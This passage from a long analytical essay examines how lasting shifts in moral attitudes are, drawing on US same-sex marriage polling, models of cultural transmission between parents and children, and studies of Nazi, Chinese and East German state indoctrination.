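In 1996, 27 per cent of American adults thought same-sex marriage should be legal. By 2022 the figure had reached 71 per cent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). It stayed there in 2023 and has fallen every year since, to 65 per cent in May 2026.

Support for same-sex marriage rose from 12 per cent in 1988 to 59 per cent in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) found that this was the largest change among 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had asked about at least three times over ten years or more. On average, those attitudes moved by about 8 percentage points between the first survey and the last. Few experts expected the rise. Opponents had won nearly three dozen state referendums in a row by 2008, and even a few years later some scholars thought that pressing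 for marriage would do the cause more harm than good.

### A change within generations

Moral opinions in the United States usually change because one generation replaces another, but replacement was not the main cause of the shift on same-sex marriage. According to Rosenfeld, the sociologist Dawn Baunach estimated in 2011 that it accounted for less than half of the change. Kranjac and Wagmiller reached a similar result for a related question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all". The share of Americans who agreed rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 27 points of that rise to people changing their minds and 17 to replacement.

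Until 1991, cohort replacement and intracohort change (people changing their minds) nearly cancelled out, because new cohorts were more accepting while existing ones were becoming less so. Between 1991 and 2002, intracohort change added 9.6 points and replacement added 4.9. Between 2002 and 2018, they added 21.0 and 8.2 points. Replacement sped up only slightly, from about 0.3 points a year before 1991 to 0.5 after 2002, while intracohort change went from subtracting 0.3 points a year to adding 1.3.

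Rosenfeld dates the shift in attitudes to around 1992. In 1991, 77 per cent of Americans said that gay sex was "always wrong"; by 1993 that had fallen to 66 per cent. The older generations had been growing more hostile for nearly two decades, but then people aged about 20, 40 and 60 all began to soften their views at roughly the same time. This is a clear period effect, so any explanation has to account for the change among older people as well as the young.

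### How much was due to advocacy?

Both sides tried to change people's minds throughout these years, but opponents of same-sex marriage had far more money. Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation, took in an average of more than $150 million a year between 1990 and 2010, in 2015 dollars. The five largest national gay rights groups together did not reach $50 million a year until 2008. Rosenfeld concludes that resources alone can't explain who won. Focus on the Family also spent money on other causes, so the comparison overstates the imbalance, but probably not by enough to reverse it.

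Personal contact is a stronger candidate. In *Newsweek* polls that Rosenfeld analysed, the share of Americans with a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 23 per cent in 1985 to 67 per cent in 2008. In a statistical model of those polls, a person with a 35 per cent chance of supporting same-sex marriage would have a 53 per cent chance if they had such a friend or acquaintance. This link may partly reflect gay people coming out first to those they expect to be sympathetic. Rosenfeld allowed for age, party, region and other known predictors of support, but polls don't record everything that makes people sympathetic.

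*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) handles this objection better. It used a panel of 1,378 people who answered the same questions in 2008, 2014 and 2016, and compared each person only with their own earlier answers. This removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as their upbringing. People who gained a gay friend or relative, or learned that they had one, became about 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. Support also grew among people who went to church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained a qualification.

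These effects on individuals are large, but few people experienced them. The share with gay friends or relatives rose only from 64 to 71 per cent during the panel, so an effect of 20 points would raise national support by about 1.5 points. Lee and Mutz calculate that contact, religion and education together explain about 4 of the 13 points by which support for full marriage rights rose, leaving about 9 unexplained. They looked for evidence that Democrats and Black Americans had followed President Obama, that Catholics had followed Pope Francis, and that people in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage had followed the law, but found none.

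Contact may have mattered more than this suggests. Nearly two thirds of the panel already knew someone gay in 2008, and if contact works slowly, some of the unexplained 9 points could be a delayed effect of friendships from the 1990s. Rosenfeld found that support for same-sex marriage rose about 17 years after gay friendships did, on a similar slope. That is weak evidence, since almost any two steadily rising lines will match if one is moved far enough.

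It is also hard to say whether contact counts as advocacy. A man who tells his sister that he is gay may not be trying to change public opinion. But Rosenfeld argues that the AIDS epidemic pushed gay men to come out because they needed to organise and raise money. Many had discovered that, without marriage, they had no right to visit a dying partner in hospital or to inherit from him. Contact later became a deliberate tactic. After the highest court in Massachusetts ordered the state in 2003 to allow same-sex marriage, opponents backed by the governor and the Catholic Church tried to amend the state constitution. Campaigners introduced legislators to married same-sex couples from their districts. Some legislators had never talked to an openly gay person before, and the amendment failed.

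Politicians and the media also had some influence, although nobody has measured how much. Rosenfeld notes that opinion began to turn around the time of Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Clinton promised to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces and spoke of them as part of a common America when he accepted the Democratic nomination. No major-party nominee had done anything like it before. The timing suggests that his campaign affected opinion, but a single coincidence can't establish a cause, and Clinton later signed two laws that set gay rights back. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention the growing number of gay characters on television and a shift in the public argument from religious morality to civil rights, but their method can't separate these influences.

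### What legalisation did

Court rulings are partly a product of advocacy, since someone has to bring the case, so campaigners could claim some credit if a ruling also changed people's attitudes. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, tested whether this happened around the June 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Before the ruling, they gave more than 1,600 people an article about the case, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. People who read that the Court would probably rule in favour became more supportive and thought other Americans were more supportive too.

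Tankard and Paluck surveyed another 1,063 people five times over the five months around the real ruling. Afterwards, these people thought the public was more in favour of same-sex marriage than they had thought before, but their own opinions hadn't changed. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* adds that this was true of both liberals and conservatives. A new belief about what everyone else thinks might take longer than five months to change a person's own view.

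Ofosu and colleagues (2019) studied a longer period. Anti-gay bias fell faster in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. In the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court's ruling, bias had been falling but rose afterwards. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told the online magazine Inverse that the ruling had probably made people there feel their values were under threat, and that the effect had probably evened out since.

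However, states do not legalise same-sex marriage at random. They may do it when local opinion is already moving quickly, in which case the law would be as much a result of the change as a cause. Lee and Mutz also did not find any extra movement in newly legalising states, which counts against a large effect on private opinion. On balance, the law seems to have changed Americans' beliefs about each other more reliably than their own views.

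None of these studies can show how much support there would have been without a gay rights movement. Marriage probably would not have reached the courts when it did without people working to get it there, so advocacy probably explains a good deal of the timing. How much of the 44-point rise it explains is much less certain, because Americans were becoming less religious and better educated anyway, and many gay people would have come out to their families even without an organised campaign.

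### Who moved back

Most of the decline since 2022 has been among Republicans. Gallup found that 55 per cent of them supported same-sex marriage in 2021 and 2022, but 37 per cent did in May 2026. Support fell by 6 points to 67 per cent among independents and stayed at 87 per cent among Democrats. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023, although support for legal marriage did not fall that year. The share is now 62 per cent. Republicans' views on whether such relations are morally acceptable are back to where they were between 2005 and 2014.

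Surveys disagree about how far Republican support has fallen. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 22,000 adults during 2025, puts Republican support for same-sex marriage at 49 per cent, up from 34 per cent in 2015. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting year, since support can be below its 2022 peak and still well above its 2015 level. But that doesn't explain a 12-point gap between two surveys taken about a year apart. The people who call themselves Republicans also change from year to year, so the party's average can move without anyone changing their mind. The two organisations agree about the country as a whole. PRRI also found 69 per cent support in 2022 and 65 per cent in 2025.

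PRRI's results by age are more surprising. It asked about same-sex marriage and about laws against discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations:

| Per cent in favour | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination laws, ages 18–29 | 80 | 70 |
| Nondiscrimination laws, ages 65 and over | 61 | 74 |
| Same-sex marriage, ages 18–29 | 71 | 67 |
| Same-sex marriage, ages 65 and over | 41 | 61 |

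For people aged 18 to 29, the table mostly compares two cohorts at the same age, because most of those in the group in 2015 had turned 30 by 2025. The later cohort is less supportive, but this does not show that the young people of 2015 turned against gay rights. Many of the people over 65 in 2025 were already over 65 in 2015, but others had aged into the group and some of its oldest members had died.

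The question about discrimination also covers transgender people, and this may explain much of the fall. PRRI attributes the decline among the young largely to young Republicans, whose support for these laws dropped from 74 to 50 per cent. Their support for same-sex marriage was stable over the same decade. If they had simply become more hostile to gay people, both figures should have fallen. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think changing one's gender is morally acceptable fell from 46 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2026. But attitudes to transgender people can't be the whole explanation, because support for same-sex marriage fell from 75 to 64 per cent among young independents.

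### The forecasts that failed

Psychologists had forecast that prejudice would keep falling, based on data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of bias. One kind of test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, "gay" and "good" share a key, compared with when "gay" and "bad" do. A score of zero means no difference in speed. Researchers call a preference measured this way implicit. The site also measures explicit preferences by asking people directly which group they prefer.

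*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) compared the results of 2.5 million American tests from 2021 to 2024 with forecasts based on data from 2007 to 2020. There was good reason to trust the forecasts, because the same method had correctly predicted the results for 2016 to 2020. The forecasts covered six topics, including race, age and body weight, and predicted that bias would keep falling or hold steady on each, but it rose on all six. Implicit anti-gay bias was forecast to fall by 44 per cent but rose by 9 per cent. Explicit anti-gay bias rose by 10 per cent.

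These percentages make the reversal sound bigger than it was. The volunteers' implicit score had fallen from 0.31 in 2007 to 0.11, and its rise to 0.12 undid only about a twentieth of that improvement. The explicit score rose by about 0.01 on a seven-point scale. The forecasts were wrong about the direction, but nearly all the monthly results fell within their 95 per cent prediction range.

Implicit bias scores rose more among young people, from 0.02 to 0.07, than among older people, from 0.26 to 0.27. On the explicit measure, young people went from a slight preference for gay people to almost no preference. They are still much less biased than older people, and part of what the study counts as rising bias is a shift from favouring gay people towards neutrality.

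On the explicit measure, anti-gay bias rose by about a quarter of a point among young conservatives of both sexes and fell by about an eighth of a point among young liberals. These changes are hard to reconcile with the rise of 0.16 among young people as a whole, unless bias rose even more among moderates, whom the breakdown leaves out. Young people may therefore be dividing by politics rather than turning against gay people as a group.

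People choose to visit the website, often for a class or work training, and they are more liberal and better educated than the country's population. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the results to keep the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics constant, and found the same trends among people taking a test for the first time. Weighting can't correct for changes in why people visit, although the trends were also similar whether people came for an assignment or by word of mouth. Gallup's polls, which aim to represent the whole country, also show that acceptance has slipped.

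The researchers also looked for a cause. States that voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020 had more anti-gay bias, but the bias did not rise faster there. Rises in bias against transgender people did not come before rises in anti-gay bias, as would be expected if the first had spilled over into the second. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity, political division and hostile rhetoric combined to make people less tolerant. This would explain why bias rose on so many unrelated topics at once, but they proposed it after seeing the results and have not tested it.

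### Abandonment or recalibration?

Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) report in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* that the share of Americans who say the country needs to do more to secure equal rights for gay and lesbian people fell from 50 per cent in 2020 to 39 per cent in 2025. They argue that this is what we should expect once a movement has won most of what it asked for, and that young people have not abandoned gay rights. By 2021, six in ten Americans expected gay and lesbian people to gain influence under President Biden, and large companies were advertising their support. They also cite a report that found that men born in the 2000s hold much the same views on same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s.

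Their account also suggests why the next cohort might care less. Many millennials grew up hearing religious leaders condemn homosexuality, and about a third of those raised in religious households left their childhood church over its treatment of gay people. Religious leaders now talk about the subject less, so people who came of age later had less to react against. They may also have first encountered gay rights as the official position of their school or employer.

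Recalibration is a good explanation for the answers about whether to do more, but a weaker one for the answers to Gallup's questions. Someone who thinks the movement has achieved its aims has no reason to stop believing that same-sex marriage should be legal, or to start believing that gay relationships are immoral. The falls among Republicans of 18 points on legality and 21 on morality look like a real change of view, even if Gallup has overstated it. Cox and colleagues' argument is stronger for young people, most of whom still support both same-sex marriage and laws against discrimination.

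### What is left of the gain

Support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022 and has since fallen by 6, so 86 per cent of the gain remains. This is not a strict retention rate, because nobody knows how much of the gain advocates caused, and only a few years have passed since the peak. If the gain kept shrinking at the pace of 2023 to 2026, less than a quarter of it would be left after thirty years. But three years of decline are a poor basis for a thirty-year forecast. Someone extending the trend in 1991 would have wrongly predicted that each generation would become more hostile as it aged, and someone extending it in 2020 would have wrongly predicted that bias would keep falling.

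Votes in Virginia suggest that the gain is fairly solid. In 2006 Virginians added a ban on same-sex marriage to their state constitution with 57 per cent of the vote, according to a broadcast on public television station TPT. On 3 November 2026, after three years of falling national support, they voted to remove it, as WHRO's *Virginia voters sign off on all 3 constitutional amendments* (2026) reports. The new text affirms that two adults may marry regardless of sex, gender or race. The ban had been unenforceable since the Supreme Court's ruling, so the vote had no immediate effect, but it would matter if the Court reversed itself.

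Cohort replacement will probably not add much to support from here. In 2015, adults under 30 were 30 points more likely than those over 65 to support same-sex marriage. That gap is now 6 points, and on nondiscrimination laws it has disappeared. PRRI's figures show support for those laws rising from 71 per cent in 2015 to 80 per cent by 2022, much faster than the young replacing the old could have raised it, and then falling to 72 per cent in 2025.

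## How values pass from parents and peers to children

For a moral change to outlive the people who first accepted it, their children have to learn it. Researchers distinguish vertical transmission, in which children learn values from their parents, from oblique transmission, in which they learn them from other adults and the wider society, including state-employed teachers. If a campaign persuades a mother that keeping hens in cages is wrong, her daughter may learn this from her, and the children next door may learn it from her example.

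### A model of copying

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, set out a model that combines vertical and oblique transmission. Each family has one parent and one child. Every adult holds either view A (say, that cages are wrong) or view B (that they are acceptable). A child takes the parent's view with probability *d*, and otherwise copies an adult chosen at random. The value of *d* can differ with the parent's view, so it is *dA* for parents who hold A and *dB* for parents who hold B.

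If a share *q* of adults hold A, their children end up with A with probability *dA* + (1 − *dA*)*q*. Children of B parents do so with probability (1 − *dB*)*q*. Adding up both groups of children gives the share who hold A in the next generation:

next *q* = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*dA* − *dB*)

Suppose that 10 per cent of adults hold A, that *dA* is 0.5 and that *dB* is 0.2. Out of 100 children, 10 have A parents. Five of those learn A at home and five copy a random adult, so on average 5.5 of the 10 end up holding A. The other 90 children have B parents. Eighteen of them learn B at home and 72 copy a random adult, who holds A in 7.2 cases on average. A's share in the new generation is therefore 5.5 + 7.2 = 12.7 per cent, and more than half of the children who hold A have B parents.

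If *dA* and *dB* are equal, the share stays at 10 per cent whatever their value, because each view gains as many children from the other as it loses. If a campaign raised the share from 10 to 20 per cent in one town, that town would therefore stay 10 points ahead of an otherwise identical one, which is a retention rate of 1. With *dA* at 0.5 and *dB* at 0.2, the gap would grow to 12.1 points in a generation. With those two values swapped, it would shrink to 7.9.

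However, better teaching at home spreads a view slowly. With *dA* at 0.5 and *dB* at 0.2, view A would take eight generations, or about 240 years, to grow from 10 per cent to a majority. That is far too slow to explain the shift on same-sex marriage.

The model also assumes that children who learn from people outside the home copy anyone, however unusual that person's opinion. They may prefer to copy the majority. Suppose that *dA* and *dB* are both 0.5, and that a child who doesn't take the parent's view looks at three random adults and adopts the view held by at least two of them. A view held by 10 per cent then falls to 6.4 per cent in one generation and 3.8 per cent in two, but a view held by more than half grows. If a campaign lifted support from 45 to 55 per cent in one of two identical towns, the 10-point gap between them would widen to about 12.5 points in a generation. Eventually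 everyone in one town would hold the view and nobody in the other would.

### Why a minority view can survive

If the probabilities of passing on each view are fixed and unequal, one view eventually takes over completely. Yet some religious minorities have lasted for many generations. Bisin and Verdier explain this by proposing that minority parents try harder to pass on their views. They assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own values, which they call "imperfect empathy". Parents therefore want their children to share their views, but teaching takes time and effort.

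The effort is only worthwhile if the child would otherwise have picked up the other view. When 90 per cent of adults agree with a parent, nine in ten children who copy a random adult will get the parent's view anyway. When 10 per cent agree, nine in ten will get the other one. In Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, the cost of teaching rises with the square of the effort, and parents choose:

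*dA* = (1 − *q*) × *VA*

*dB* = *q* × *VB*

*VA* measures how much an A parent minds having a child who holds B, and *VB* measures the reverse. The share stops changing when *dA* equals *dB*, which happens at:

*q* = *VA* / (*VA* + *VB*)

If *VA* is 0.2 and *VB* is 0.8, for example, the share of people who hold A settles at 20 per cent. Below that, A parents put more effort into teaching their view than B parents do, and the share rises. Above it, A parents make less effort and the share falls, so both views survive indefinitely.

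Suppose a campaign doubles the share of people who hold a view from 20 to 40 per cent. The share falls to 35 per cent in the next generation, then 32, and keeps falling towards 20, because the process that stops a minority from dying out also shrinks one that has grown. The view persists, but the campaign's effect on how many people hold it fades. To make a permanent difference, the campaign would have to change how much parents mind whether their children share their view. If it raised *VA* to 0.8, the share would settle at 50 per cent, even if the campaign had converted nobody directly.

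This all depends on parents being able to counteract a society that disagrees with them. Bisin and Verdier also consider a version they call "It takes a village to raise a child", in which teaching at home works only if the child also meets a role model who agrees with the parent. Parents in a small minority would usually fail, so they make little effort. If both sides care equally about their children sharing their view, a view held by less than half the population dies out. In another version, parents can choose their children's neighbours, peers and teachers, and the minority survives. Converts who live near each other may therefore pass their view to more children than the same number scattered across a country.

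When an attitude is a matter of degree, a child may end up between the parent and the rest of society. Suppose a campaign has raised one family's concern for hens to 8 on a ten-point scale, in a society that now averages 4. If each child lands halfway between the parent and the average, the family's concern falls to 6, then 5, then 4.5 over three generations. But if every family gives the parent the same weight, society's average stays at 4, because other families' concern rises as this family's falls. A researcher who followed only the converts' descendants would think the campaign's effect had nearly vanished, when it had spread to the rest of society.

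Moderate views may be especially hard to hand down. Bisin and Verdier describe work by Wu and Zhang on a society with two extreme ideologies and a moderate one. If parents at each extreme object to the opposite extreme at least twice as much as to the centre, they put so much more effort than moderates into teaching their children that the moderate view disappears. A compromise that ends a moral dispute could be lost this way, even if most people were content with it at the time.

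### Do children resemble their parents?

Children's views resemble their parents' views but don't simply reproduce them, or cohorts would not differ as much as they do. In *Politics across Generations*, Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2009) compared Americans who were high school seniors in 1965 with their parents, and later with their own children. Parents passed on their political views in much the same way in both generations. Children resembled their parents more closely when the family often talked about politics and when the parents' views were consistent over time.

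This finding suggests that recent converts are less effective at passing on a view than people who have always held it. A father who changes his mind about cages when his daughter is 14 has already spent years teaching her, through what he says or eats, that they are acceptable. If he then drifts back to his old opinion, as most adults in the American panel surveys did, his message to her changes again. A campaign may do better by getting parents to talk about the subject at home than by winning their silent agreement.

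Researchers have studied in more detail how trust passes between generations, although trust is not quite a moral attitude. In *The intergenerational transmission of risk and trust attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012) found that children's willingness to trust people and to take risks follows both their parents' attitudes and those common in the area where they live. They also found that people tend to marry others with similar attitudes, which makes it easier for each parent to pass theirs on. An earlier version of the paper describes the correlation between parents and children as strong and robust. It also reports that the survey answers predict how people behave in experiments with real stakes, so children are probably not just repeating what they have heard their parents say.

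These results support the model's basic assumption that children learn both from their parents and from the people around them. They don't test its more surprising prediction, that parents try harder to pass on their values when fewer people share them. Children could also resemble their neighbours for other reasons, since neighbours share schools, employers and crime rates as well as opinions.

According to *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009), the family and other shared surroundings have an important influence on political attitudes in adolescence. Among people in their early twenties who have left home, there is evidence of a sizeable genetic influence, which then stays stable through adult life. Shared genes would therefore make adults resemble their parents politically to some extent even if the parents had never mentioned politics.

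A campaign can change a parent's mind but not the genes the parent passes on. Suppose one group of parents is 10 points more opposed to cages than another, and their children are 4 points more opposed. If half of the children's gap is genetic, persuading the less opposed parents to catch up would move their children by only 2 points. The influence of upbringing also seems to weaken just as people leave home and start to settle their adult opinions. Correlations between parents and children should therefore be read as an upper limit on what persuading parents can achieve at home, though persuaded parents may also influence other people's children.

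### When the old answers stop working

Some attitudes seem to survive in particular towns for centuries, but whole societies have also dropped their customs within a generation. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) mention the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which replaced its traditional practices with European ones. They propose that whether customs persist depends partly on how stable conditions are. Customs that suited grandparents are probably still useful to their grandchildren if the climate has stayed much the same, but they become outdated if conditions keep changing.

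In their model, every person has to choose between two actions, only one of which suits current conditions. The right one earns a payoff *β* and the wrong one loses the same amount. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs nothing. Everyone else pays a cost *κ* to find out which action is right. In each generation there is a probability *p* of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. The share of traditionalists settles at:

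(*κ* − *pβ*) / (*κ*(1 − *p*))

or at zero if *p* is *κ*/*β* or more. If finding out costs half as much as the right action earns, 89 per cent of people follow tradition when the chance of a shock is 10 per cent, 57 per cent do when it is 30 per cent, and nobody does when it is 50 per cent. Unless conditions never change, some people always have to check for themselves, because if everyone copied, nobody would notice that the old answer had stopped working.

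Giuliano and Nunn tested whether tradition matters less to people whose ancestors lived in climates that varied more from one generation to the next. They used temperature records reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations and measured how much the average temperature varied between them in the places where each people's ancestors lived. Across countries, an increase of one standard deviation in this variability was associated with a fall of 0.20 points, on a six-point scale, in how much people now say tradition matters to them. Among ethnic groups living in the same country, the fall was only 0.08 points, so other differences between countries probably explain part of the larger figure.

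Customs also persisted less in countries where ancestral climates had been less stable. A 10-point difference between countries in the share of women in the labour force in 1970 predicted a 6.6-point difference in 2012 where ancestral climates had been most stable, but almost no difference where they had been least stable. In the United States, children of immigrants from countries with changeable climates were less likely to marry someone of the same ancestry or to speak their ancestral language at home.

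Other economists have challenged the results for individuals. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the published descriptions of the analysis with its code and reported 26 coding mistakes. Some of the data on Native American languages, for example, came from the 1930 census, which had not asked the necessary questions. After they corrected what they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates they examined were indistinguishable from zero. They did not re-examine the comparisons between countries.

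In their reply, *A Note on “Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change”*, Giuliano and Nunn (2024) say that their tables are correct and that most of the supposed mistakes are reasonable choices about whom to include. They have a good case for keeping people who live outside metropolitan areas, which is one of the most important of these choices. Dropping these people removes 65 per cent of the main Native American sample and cuts the number of ethnic groups from 83 to 30. Giuliano and Nunn accept that some estimates weaken considerably without them.

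The most direct test of transmission held up better. In Bertoli and colleagues' corrected figures, Americans with foreign ancestry whose parents speak an ancestral language at home are still clearly less likely to speak it themselves if their ancestors' climate was changeable. This supports the general idea, but the size of the effect is uncertain and, within a single country, probably small.

The reasoning may also not apply to moral views. A farmer who follows outdated advice about when to plant will find out at the next harvest, but someone who inherits a mistaken view about caged hens may never discover it. On the other hand, speaking an ancestral language in Chicago has no practical connection to the climate of the old country. If that climate still affects whether descendants keep the language, peoples may inherit a general readiness to keep or drop traditions of any kind. Campaigners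 would then find it easiest to introduce a new moral view in the societies where it is least likely to last.

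## Values taught by states, after the regime has gone

Governments have tried to change the values of whole populations with tools that advocacy campaigns lack, such as compulsory schooling, control of the press and punishment for dissent. These tools reach almost everyone, and they start and stop on known dates, so researchers can compare people who went to school a few years apart or on different sides of a border. Much of the evidence comes from Germany, where two such regimes collapsed in the twentieth century.

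### Schooling under the Nazis

Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial hatred in every subject, and children had to join the Hitler Youth. Racial ideology filled 45 of the 105 pages in the organization's official training handbook. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. Respondents used a seven-point scale to answer whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for money. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to all three questions.

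About 4 per cent of the sample met this test, but about 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. After allowing for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, and 3.9 points more likely than other people born before 1950. Ageing probably does not explain this, because if antisemitism rose steadily with age, people born in the 1920s would have been more antisemitic still.

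But people born in the 1920s had spent more of their youth under the Nazis, and the men among them were no more likely than usual to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth plausibly suggest that this is because many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which suffered very high casualties. They found that fewer men born in the 1920s had survived in places with more antisemitic activity, and that women born in that decade were more likely than usual to be committed antisemites. Still, people born in the 1930s also shared a childhood of war and defeat, and the surveys can't fully separate the effects of that experience from the effects of what they were taught.

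If the teaching was responsible, its effect was still visible 50 to 60 years after the regime fell, in a country where antisemitism had become taboo. No retention rate can be calculated, because nobody measured the difference in 1945.

### A cleaner test of textbooks

China's curriculum reform gives better evidence that lessons themselves change attitudes. Between 2004 and 2010, provinces switched at different times to new high school politics textbooks, which the government openly intended to shape students' beliefs. Students in the same province who started high school a year apart could study different books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared students who had used the old and new books, allowing for lasting differences between provinces and nationwide differences between year groups.

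Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Most of these shifts were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers moved attitudes by up to 0.08 standard deviations with one conversation, so three years with the new textbooks had perhaps twice the effect. However, the two studies measured different attitudes in different countries. The Chinese students who used the old books had also learned politics from the Communist Party, so comparing them with students who used the new books shows only what the new edition added.

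The students may have given the answers they were taught without believing them, though Cantoni and colleagues point out that the survey was private and that many answers were unflattering. For example, 65 per cent of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale. Fewer than one in five invited students took part, but when the researchers later surveyed 347 who had not responded, the effects went in the same direction as in the main survey on 8 of 12 measures.

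However, the students had left school only one to four years earlier, and the same party was still in power. The study is good evidence that a state can teach political attitudes, but it can't show whether those attitudes would last after the regime had gone.

### Teaching with and against existing prejudice

Nazi teaching had its largest effect where people were already prejudiced. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier prejudice by votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. In the third of districts where these parties had done worst, just over 2 per cent of people in the modern surveys were committed antisemites, compared with nearly 8 per cent in the third where they had done best. The increase among people who grew up under the Nazis was also greatest in districts that had supported these parties. Differences in exposure to radio and cinema explained much less. Voth told the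 Jerusalem Post (Sokol 2015) that indoctrination has to be "compatible to something people already believe".

China's reform also failed to make students care more about the environment, which was one of its aims. Their attitudes moved slightly the other way, though not by enough to rule out chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted them to value. But the books said relatively little about the environment, so the result is weak evidence that students resisted the lesson.

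Occupied Germany is a better example of teaching that contradicted people's beliefs. After 1945 the Allies took over newspapers, rewrote school curricula, made citizens visit former concentration camps and required millions to fill in questionnaires about their past. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, compared the four occupation zones half a century later. Antisemitism was higher in the former American and French zones than in the British and Soviet ones, even after controlling for prewar voting. They argue that investigating and punishing much of the population caused resentment, while the British concentrated on major offenders and seemed fairer.

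This lesson for campaigners rests on a comparison of only four zones, which differed in many other ways. The Soviet zone, for example, went on to have four decades of communist rule. Attitudes also differ widely within the supposedly heavy-handed zones. Pepinsky, Goodman and Ziller (2024) note in *Modeling Spatial Heterogeneity and Historical Persistence* that average intolerance of outsiders is half a standard deviation higher in Bavaria than in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, although American and French forces had occupied both.

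### The dispute over concentration camps

Regional differences of this kind were also central to a dispute about concentration camps. Homola, Pereira and Tavits argued in 2020 that Germans who live nearer to former Nazi camps are more intolerant. They proposed that people near a camp had eased their discomfort by adopting the regime's beliefs, and that later generations had inherited those beliefs.

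Pepinsky and colleagues reanalysed the data but compared people only with others in the same federal state. In a survey of 2,075 people, living near a camp was no longer linked to intolerance, resentment of immigrants or support for the far right. In the 2017 national election results, the pattern reversed, and the far right won a slightly larger share of the vote in places farther from a camp.

Homola, Pereira and Tavits had already objected that, if the camps had helped to shape the states, comparing only neighbours within a state would hide some of the camps' effect. But Pepinsky and colleagues show that many state borders are older than the camps, and they got the same results using the borders of the 1920s. Their critique is convincing and leaves little reason to think that distance from a camp affects attitudes today.

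Regional character could explain the differences found between districts and between occupation zones. It is a weaker objection to the finding about people born in the 1930s, because it doesn't explain why people born in one decade differ from those born in the next.

### East Germans and the role of the state

East Germans lived under communism from 1945 to 1990. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) studied whether this had changed what East Germans expected of government. Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, which asked in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to choose the state, even when their economic circumstances were similar. The difference was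 greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

The panel survey repeated the same questions in 2017, and the differences had narrowed more slowly than that forecast implied. East Germans were 17.8 points more likely than West Germans to favour state support for the sick in 1997, 11.3 points in 2002 and 9.8 points in 2017. The retention formula gives a rate of only 0.07 per generation for the first five years and 0.75 for the next fifteen. If the gap kept narrowing in a straight line at the later pace, it would not close until 2115. The date would be 2225 for support for people who need care, but for the unemployed it would have been 2025.

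One reason for the slowdown is that the views of individual East and West Germans almost stopped converging. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap on support for the unemployed narrowed by 6.8 points in the full sample, but by only 0.5 among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. Most of the narrowing therefore came from cohort replacement. Among the people who answered every time, support for state provision rose in the West and by roughly as much in the East.

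The early fall may also have had less to do with communism than it seems. The first survey took place seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had lost their jobs, and some of their support for state provision may have been a reaction to that. As in Aston and Birley, the gap later narrowed while the attitude spread. After 2002 East Germans became more favourable to state provision on four of the five questions, but West Germans moved further in the same direction.

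### Were the two Germanies alike to begin with?

All this assumes that East and West Germans would have held similar views if the country had not been divided. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations already differed before 1945, although *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's work, describes them as almost indistinguishable. The border mostly followed the boundaries of older states and provinces. In 1925, blue-collar workers were about 47 per cent of the labour force in the future East and 36 per cent in the future West. In December 1924, left-wing parties won about 41 per cent of the vote in the East and 25 per cent in the West.

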